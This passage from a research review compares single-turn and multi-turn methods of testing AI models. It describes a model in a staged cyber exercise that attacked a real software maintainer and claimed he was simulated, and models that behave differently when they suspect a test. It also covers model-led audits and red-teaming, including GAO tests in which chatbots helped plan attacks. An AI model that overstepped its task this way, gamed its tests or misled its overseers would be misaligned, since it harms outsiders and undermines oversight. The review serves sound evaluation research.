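Sheshadri and colleagues also tried Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents a situation and plays it out with the target over many turns. They ran its first version on every target, using 106 scenario instructions. The auditing agent could then read summaries of the 50 conversations Petri rated most concerning or bizarre, along with full transcripts.

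The clearest success was with a model that defers to users even when they are wrong. The agent identified this behaviour in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts, compared with 17 with ordinary chat. Staged conversations probably helped because the behaviour can only appear when a user gets something wrong. But the improvement can't be attributed to extra turns alone, because the default agent could also hold long conversations, and Petri also provided ready-made situations and many more conversations.

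The result was reversed for a model that withholds information when users might harm animals. Ordinary chat identified the behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, while the agent with Petri identified it in only 37. The gain on one behaviour and the loss on the other almost cancel out. Over all 14 behaviours, the agent did worse with Petri, at 30.9%.

Part of the trouble was that most of the scenarios concerned opportunities for serious sabotage. The way the agent used the transcripts also contributed. After reading the summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent did. In half of these runs, it asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, that the default agent almost never raised. The increasingly excitable model did show its growing enthusiasm in the staged conversations, and the summaries described it directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.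 Several of the researchers had also built Petri, so there is no reason to suspect that they made it look worse than it is.

### When the auditor knows what kind of secret to look for

Cywiński and colleagues gave their auditor an easier task by specifying what kind of secret the target was keeping, so it only had to work out the content. Besides the Taboo models, which hid a secret word, they trained models to answer according to the user's gender while denying any knowledge of it. They trained another model to follow coded instructions, such as to reply in three sentences, and to conceal them.

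Started replies and sampling the user's side both led to the secret more than 90% of the time for the gender and the coded instructions. Both formats did poorly on the Taboo models. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to training that strongly suppressed the secret word in English, and asking for the word in another language improved the results notably. They also showed the models a series of invented dialogues in which an assistant gave away its secrets. This had little effect, so a false precedent doesn't always work as well as the forged receipts did in the payment tests.

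In AuditBench, by contrast, the same two formats added nothing without a helper. One likely reason is that an unfinished sentence can draw out a hidden word or fact more easily than a tendency to defer to users. Cywiński and colleagues had also tuned their opening words on separate prompts, while Sheshadri and colleagues' agent had to write its own. AuditBench's training against confession also included attacks that used started replies, so those models had been trained to resist them. A format's success therefore depends on what the auditor already knows and what the target's training covered, as well as on who speaks.

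Every trial in Cywiński and colleagues' comparison used a single reply. They point out that a person or a capable model might get the same secrets through a multi-turn conversation with no special format. Escalation and adaptive questioning remain untested on these models, although scoring would be simple because the right answers are known.

### How Petri stages a situation

Unlike models with planted behaviours, real models have no list of known failures to check an audit against. Developers still need to know how a model would act if, for example, it came across private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing. Petri lets them stage that situation rather than wait for it to happen.

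A researcher starts with a seed instruction, which describes the situation to explore. An auditor model turns the seed into a full scenario by writing the system prompt and the user's messages, and by making up the results when the target model uses a tool such as search or email. The auditor reads each reply before it continues, and it can roll the conversation back to try another path. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with misuse. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 built-in seeds.

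Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025. It handed the tool to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, in May 2026, when Petri 3.0 was released (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic hopes the move will make Petri's results more credible as neutral evidence. Version 3 separates the auditor from the target so that researchers can change each independently. It also connects Petri to Bloom, a tool for studying one chosen behaviour in depth. Meridian Labs reports smaller updates since version 3.0.3. AuditBench used the first version, so its figure of 30.9% may not apply to the current one.

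In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 seeds on every target, and three judges scored each of the 362 transcripts per target. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It would take an action nobody had asked for, then misrepresent it when questioned. A test that ended with the action would have missed the lie. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores mean little, since they depend on how many seeds give a behaviour the chance to appear. The scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often real users would meet a failure.

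### Asking and acting in the AISI replays

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a staged cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic reports that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which was then its standard practice, and that the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

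In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this case without internet access. When a long task no longer fits into a model's input, the software replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took a summary from the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the code and replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added as many as 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise.

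From the same summary S, they let the model M go on in two ways:

$$r_{\text{act}} = M(\text{continue the task} \mid S), \qquad r_{\text{ask}} = M(\text{a question about the maintainer} \mid S).$$

When the model continued the task, a simulator supplied the results of its actions for up to 50 turns. Otherwise it only answered a question, such as whether the attack would harm a real person.

After about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it still carried on with the attack in every one of the 25 runs. A run counted as carrying on if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action.

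Few experiments on conversational structure are this well controlled, because the model had the same information in both branches and only the last step differed. A tester who relied on questions would have concluded that Mythos 5 understood the limits of its task. This failure differs slightly from those that jailbreak tests reveal, since the question asked about the harm rather than requesting it, but it is also hidden in practice because direct questioning gets a reassuring answer.

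When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary that explicitly told Mythos 5 not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs, down from 25. They rightly find those three runs concerning, but the drop is just as informative, because facts about the victim had not changed the model's behaviour. Mythos 5 seems to have respected a stated limit far more readily than one it had to infer from the harm.

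### Why the answers and the actions differed

Mythos 5 often claimed, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Sometimes it treated a date in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although it was itself a 2026 model. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

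They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task. The errors were one-sided, and less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them, which supports this explanation. They say their evidence about the cause is indirect because they don't know the details of the training.

Part of the gap may arise because a direct question draws the model's attention to possible harm that it might never consider while busy with a task. In the runs where models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. Researchers could test this explanation by leaving the question and the model's answer in the conversation history and then resuming the task. If the attacks stopped, the model had mainly failed to consider the harm, but if they continued, it would be acting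 against a judgement it had just written.

The size of the gap also depends on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said it would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three of them (Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5). The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack.

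Every replay began with a history in which Mythos 5 had already chosen its plan and was about to carry it out, so these rates don't show how often a model would start such an attack. A plan already under way could well have the same effect as the small requests in the persuasion experiments. Replays that began before the model chose the plan might give lower rates.

### A hundred similar scenarios

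Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the incident was a fluke by running 100 invented cybersecurity scenarios in an internal version of Petri, with Claude Opus 5 as the auditor. Each scenario began with a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. The table shows how often models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main explanation in their reasoning when they didn't.

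| Target model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
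| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The behaviour was clearly not confined to one transcript or one developer's models. The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both score zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical difficulties, so a scenario with fewer obstacles might produce a different rate. The rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs before the scenario reached its turn limit.

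These conversations were long, with a budget of 200 auditor turns. The models typically began by investigating an outside target, then built an attack and tried to deliver it. All eight frequently investigated a target but differed in how much further they went, so a short staged test would have made them look much more alike.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness may have distorted these results in both directions. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and fewer than 10% for the other models. Treating its surroundings as fake may have made GPT-6 Astra more reckless, and Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the replays for this reason. Its 32% rate in the larger test could therefore overstate what it would do with real internet access, although the attacks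 broke the rules of the exercise even if it thought the setting was fake.

The newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but their reasoning also raised the possibility that their conduct was being tested much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is better conduct and how much is better recognition of tests. This is less of a worry for Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of its conduct 45% of the time. Li and colleagues describe this difference between the ability to recognise a test and the tendency to do so unprompted.

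Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model writes that its surroundings are simulated. That seems right, because models also write this when the situation is real. Mythos 5 did so while it was attacking a real person, and OpenAI has reported such remarks in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. The advice doesn't help with a model that behaves well, though, because it might behave worse if it treated the situation as real.

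The obvious remedy is to make the scene more realistic. For version 2 of Petri, Anthropic added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. The team also revised the seeds to include more concrete background and less obvious temptations. Together, the two changes reduced signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%.

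That figure covers only recognition of the test that the models stated. Anthropic expects unspoken recognition to have fallen too, but has no firm evidence of how much. Most models misbehaved about as often after the changes as before. Recognising the test may have had little effect on their behaviour, or they may still have recognised it without saying so.

Several models took fewer unrequested actions in the revised, more realistic scenarios. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic's researchers concluded that this was likely because the opportunities to misbehave now came later and among more routine material, and some models overlooked them. A lower failure rate in a more realistic test can therefore mean that the model overlooked its chance to misbehave. Some clues that a scenario is a test are also impossible to remove. For example, testing how a model uses unusual authority requires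 giving it that authority, which may itself look suspicious.

Other improvements use material from real products. Anthropic has given the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code to build its scenes from. An add-on called Dish places the target inside the software that would surround it in actual use. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* recommends Dish for realistic assessments of coding agents, and plain Petri for testing a specific hypothesis or comparing many models. For a study of conversational structure, Dish makes the scene more believable, but the tester gives up control of the system prompt and tools.

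Even if no model ever recognised a test, staged situations could still miss sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) staged situations in which four models could have sabotaged research. They confirmed no case of sabotage, though models often refused to do the work. AISI cautions that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that AISI's current method might not catch this. To help measure this weakness, researchers could train a model to misbehave only when it judges that nobody will notice, then count how many of the same staged situations bring out the planted behaviour.

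## Human testers and ordinary long conversations

Before language models were capable enough to test one another, developers paid people to test them. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early effort at Anthropic in which 324 US crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies out of an AI assistant. The models are long out of date, but the study records in unusual detail who made the attempts and how.

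In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, each worker planned an attack, chose a topic and talked to the assistant, usually for one to four turns. After every message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Workers decided for themselves what counted as harmful, so an insult and a dangerous instruction could get the same rating.

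The workers saw two replies per turn, so they had twice as many chances to catch a failure, or eight in a four-turn conversation. The study has no matching set of single messages, so it can't show how many of the failures were hidden or whether the later turns weakened the assistant.

### Time, skill and attempts

The workers could finish at least two sets of five conversations an hour, at six minutes or less per conversation. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, or more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. The results therefore depend heavily on a small group of practised amateurs.

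These attacks were quick, but people could choose their questions and react to the replies. A model that had been shown sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant was not significantly harder to attack this way than a plain one, though it had seemed much safer in Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed questions. Huang and colleagues' trained tester later exposed a similar weakness in tests with fixed questions.

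The models that were hardest to attack used repetition as a defence. The assistant wrote 16 replies to each message, a second model ranked them, and the worker saw only the two least harmful. Suppose that each reply is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, and that the ranking is perfect. The worker then sees a harmful reply only if at least 15 of the 16 are harmful, which has probability

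$$p^{16}+16\,p^{15}(1-p).$$

If each reply has an 80% chance of being harmful, a worker who sees two filtered replies has about a 14% chance of seeing a harmful one, compared with 96% for a worker who sees two unfiltered replies. The real protection was presumably smaller, because rankings contain mistakes and replies to the same message tend to fail together. Ganguli and colleagues also found that the models with filtered replies tended to stay harmless by being evasive.

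In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues had people attack stronger defences and reported the success rate above 70% that *M2S* cites. They compared this with automated single-turn attacks, which differed in the attacker, the number of turns and the number of attempts.

Ha and colleagues later turned human conversations into single messages that worked about as well, which suggests that the choice of messages mattered most. Programs such as Crescendo have also become much better attackers and can now adapt after a refusal, as human testers do. Their results come from different models and defences, so they don't show that programs have overtaken people.

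### Four covert tests of finished products

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling their developers. The GAO published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026). The investigators took less than 12 hours on each platform to obtain information they judged sufficient to plan an attack. Two tests concerned an explosive device and two concerned the electrical grid.

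Unlike Conley and Chang, GAO tested the products as a customer would find them, so its investigators also had to deal with deleted text and suspended accounts.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the conversations in more detail. The investigators began with prewritten prompts from academic studies, the US standards agency NIST and the research organisation MITRE. These prompts failed on all four platforms. The investigators then improvised, basing each new message on the platform's last answers. They planned to stop once a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

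The later failures therefore count as hidden if the opening prompts had asked for the same thing. GAO withheld its prompts for safety reasons and says only that it used "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". The tests show that adaptive conversation succeeded where a fixed list of prompts had failed, but not whether the investigators used role-play, escalation or something else.

Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) describes one platform that locked the account after it had already supplied the information. At least one other platform deleted part of a conversation, and Brinsa says that the investigators couldn't tell whether a safeguard or an error was responsible. Tests that send a model prompts through a developer interface and count refusals would normally miss the difference between blocking an answer and locking the account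 afterwards.

### What the investigators pretended to be

According to Brinsa, the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They posed the same way when they sent the prewritten prompts that failed, so looking like a harmless user was not enough. It is unclear whether they mentioned this identity in the conversations. If it was only in the account details, the model may not have received it.

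A false purpose may have mattered more. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) quotes a letter in which Anthropic accepts that a determined tester can succeed "by misrepresenting the purpose of a request". This hints that the investigators misrepresented theirs, but Anthropic also said it could not verify the findings. To measure the effect of a claimed identity or purpose, the investigators would have had to repeat a successful conversation without the claim.

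An account can also make a user seem trustworthy before the conversation starts. According to Raw Story, SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, objected that a paid US account has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. The investigators had started with free accounts and later paid for three of the four services to get higher usage limits. By paying, they may have unintentionally loosened the moderation, at least on Grok.

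### Three bad replies out of 325

According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT replies from the tests and found that three fell short of its current policy. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) also reports that one unnamed company classified the responses to more than 300 prompts as one-third benign answers, one-third refusals and one-third redirections to something less harmful. Every platform had still given the investigators what they wanted.

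Repetition might explain part of the contrast. If each reply failed independently with a probability of 3/325, the chance of at least one failure in 325 replies would be about 95%. A failure rate below 1% for single replies is therefore poor protection against someone who can keep trying for half a day. The calculation doesn't show that sending the opening prompts 325 times would have worked, because the three bad replies came from conversations that the investigators were steering. They could have tested this by sending those prompts repeatedly in fresh conversations until the budget ran out.

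The useful information may also have come in pieces, over many replies that each looked acceptable. This is one reason the company counts and the investigators' conclusion may not conflict. OpenAI checked whether each reply met its policy, while GAO asked whether the information as a whole would help someone carry out an attack.

### How much four tests can show

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators assigned the two scenarios at random and tested each platform once. The four successes are strong evidence that such failures can happen, but give little indication of how often. Even if a patient investigator had only a 50% chance of success on each platform, all four tests would succeed one time in 16.

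The tests also can't be used to rank the products. The investigators did not disclose which platform produced which result, and a platform that failed on one scenario might have resisted the other. GAO warns that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so its figure of 12 hours, which describes what its own staff could do, shouldn't be taken as an estimate for a typical user.

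The investigators checked the answers by consulting experts and visiting the suggested places, which is much better than asking a model to grade them. Mascaro reports that they found mistakes, including roads in the wrong position and walls that would have blocked the view. They still judged the information viable, meaning that a person could probably carry out the plan. Brinsa adds that the investigators could not verify every step.

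GAO says that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. The companies objected that nobody had attempted the same task with a search engine. Without that comparison, the time saved is an estimate. The objection is weaker as a defence of the safeguards, which were supposed to withhold the plans whether or not a search engine could have supplied the facts.

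All four companies say they have improved their products since the spring. That is plausible, so the tests may overstate the risk from current versions. The same investigators could check this by repeating both scenarios on every platform with the same time limit.

### When an ordinary conversation gets long

Most people who talk to a chatbot are not trying to make it fail. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI can see far more of these conversations than outside researchers, so its admission deserves weight, but it doesn't establish whether length itself weakens the safeguards.

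A long conversation contains more replies that could go wrong. If each reply independently has a 0.1% chance of failing, about 1% of ten-reply conversations will contain a failure, compared with about 18% of 200-reply conversations, even though the safeguards haven't weakened. A rise in the failure rate per reply would be evidence of weakening.

Even a rising failure rate could have a cause other than length. People who send hundreds of messages may be more distressed than those who only ask for a recipe, and they may raise the most difficult subjects only once they feel comfortable. Lu and colleagues' measurements inside models also tied drift to a conversation's subject. Researchers could not separate the effects of length, user and subject using a log that recorded only length and failures.

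The long conversations that Ding and colleagues and Luz de Araujo and colleagues studied don't show that models generally get worse as a conversation goes on. But neither study followed a distressed person for hundreds of turns, so OpenAI could still be right about the conversations that worry it most.

### The same distress, three models

When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of users protested that its successors lacked its empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim by comparing GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, in 14 emotionally difficult conversations.

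A clinical psychologist designed the conversations, eight about mental health and six with an AI companion. Each had ten scripted user messages, identical for every model. In the first three turns the user disclosed a problem, and in the next two they asked for advice or pushed against the model's limits. Turns six and seven tested attachment and dependency, and the last three introduced a new source of stress. Running each script five times on each model produced 210 conversations and 2,100 replies.

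An automated judge scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six dimensions, taking the earlier messages into account. The table shows the averages.

| Dimension and its weight in the total | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (15%) | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Reliability (15%) | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 |
| Consistency (10%) | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 |
| Crisis detection (30%) | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
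| Advice safety (20%) | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Boundary safety (10%) | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 |
| Weighted total | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

The empathy scores were statistically indistinguishable. The later models recognised crises better but were more likely to give advice that, according to the judge, should come from a professional. In the panic-attack conversation, the advice-safety score fell from 9.68 with GPT-4o to 7.64 with GPT-5-mini.

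These changes nearly cancel out in the weighted total. GPT-5-mini's small lead depends on the weights. If crisis detection counted for 20% and advice safety for 30%, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini would both score 9.20. The original weights are defensible because a missed crisis may be worse than unsafe advice, but a developer can't tell from a single safety score which mistake a model makes.

### Where the failures appeared

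Averaging scores over a conversation also hides failures. Suppose a model scores 3.6 on two turns and 9 on the other eight. Its average is 7.9, which looks respectable even if the two bad replies came when the user most needed help.

The clearest failure Keeman and Keeman found was in a conversation with a minor who was self-harming. GPT-4o's score for crisis detection was 3.6 during the early disclosure turns, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. They report that the models differed most at moments of crisis during the conversation, and that average scores hid these differences.

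The length of the conversation can't explain such an early failure. The model may have failed because the user had only hinted at the danger so far. If so, this is a kind of hidden failure that red-teamers rarely look for, in which the user asks for nothing forbidden and the model misses something. Stating the same danger explicitly in a single message would show whether GPT-4o could recognise it.

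The effect of a turn's position is also hard to separate from the effect of its content, because every script moves through the same stages. A low score in turn six might come from the number of turns or from the subject of that turn. Moving the critical message to the start of some conversations and the end of others would separate the two. The study is a good comparison of models but provides little evidence about conversational structure.

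The fixed messages make the comparison fair but less realistic. A real user who receives a cold or misguided answer may object, change the subject or leave, but the scripted user carries on. The 70 conversations per model also came from only 14 scripts, two of which Keeman and Keeman classed as crises, so a different set of scripts could produce different results.

One of their comparisons between topics is also doubtful. They say crisis detection improved even more in the companion conversations than in the mental health ones, but by their own averages, GPT-5-mini led GPT-4o by about 0.9 points in the mental health conversations and 0.6 in the companion ones. The companion result may still be more consistent statistically.

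### Failures that nobody planned

Testers can only write scripts for problems they have thought of. Keeman and Keeman cite a study from a 2025 computing conference in which companion chatbots on several platforms ignored users' explicit refusals and continued with unwanted sexual or harassing messages, whatever relationship the user had selected in the app. In almost every red-teaming format, the user pushes and the model is supposed to refuse. A test designed around forbidden requests would have missed a model that ignores the user's refusal.

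Real users also have a history that a ten-turn script lacks. In a Harvard Business School study of the companion app Replika, about 37% of users described their companion as a partner. Someone that attached may react to a bad answer differently from a paid tester, and may not report it.

Failure rates from real use are hard to calculate. Complaints and lawsuits reveal some of the failures but not the number of similar conversations that went well. Users can also start again after a refusal or move to another account, so even a company's logs may not contain every attempt. No public study of ordinary conversations seems to count failures separately for role-play, escalation and the other formats.

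Such a count would still not give a fair ranking. People use role-play and direct questions for different purposes, so if role-play conversations failed more often, the cause might be the requests rather than the role-play. Gandalf avoids part of this problem because every player has the same objective and the game records each prompt, but its players know they are attacking a model.

Researchers can replay a real conversation from just before a failure, much as Järviniemi and colleagues did with the AISI incident. Running the replay with and without the earlier turns or an assigned persona can bring it closer to a controlled comparison. A sample of only failed conversations would exaggerate the failure rate, so it should also include similar conversations that went well.

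This works best for the next reply. After that, the user's original messages may no longer fit, because they responded to things the model didn't say this time. A simulated user can take over, as in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but from then on the conversation is a test again.
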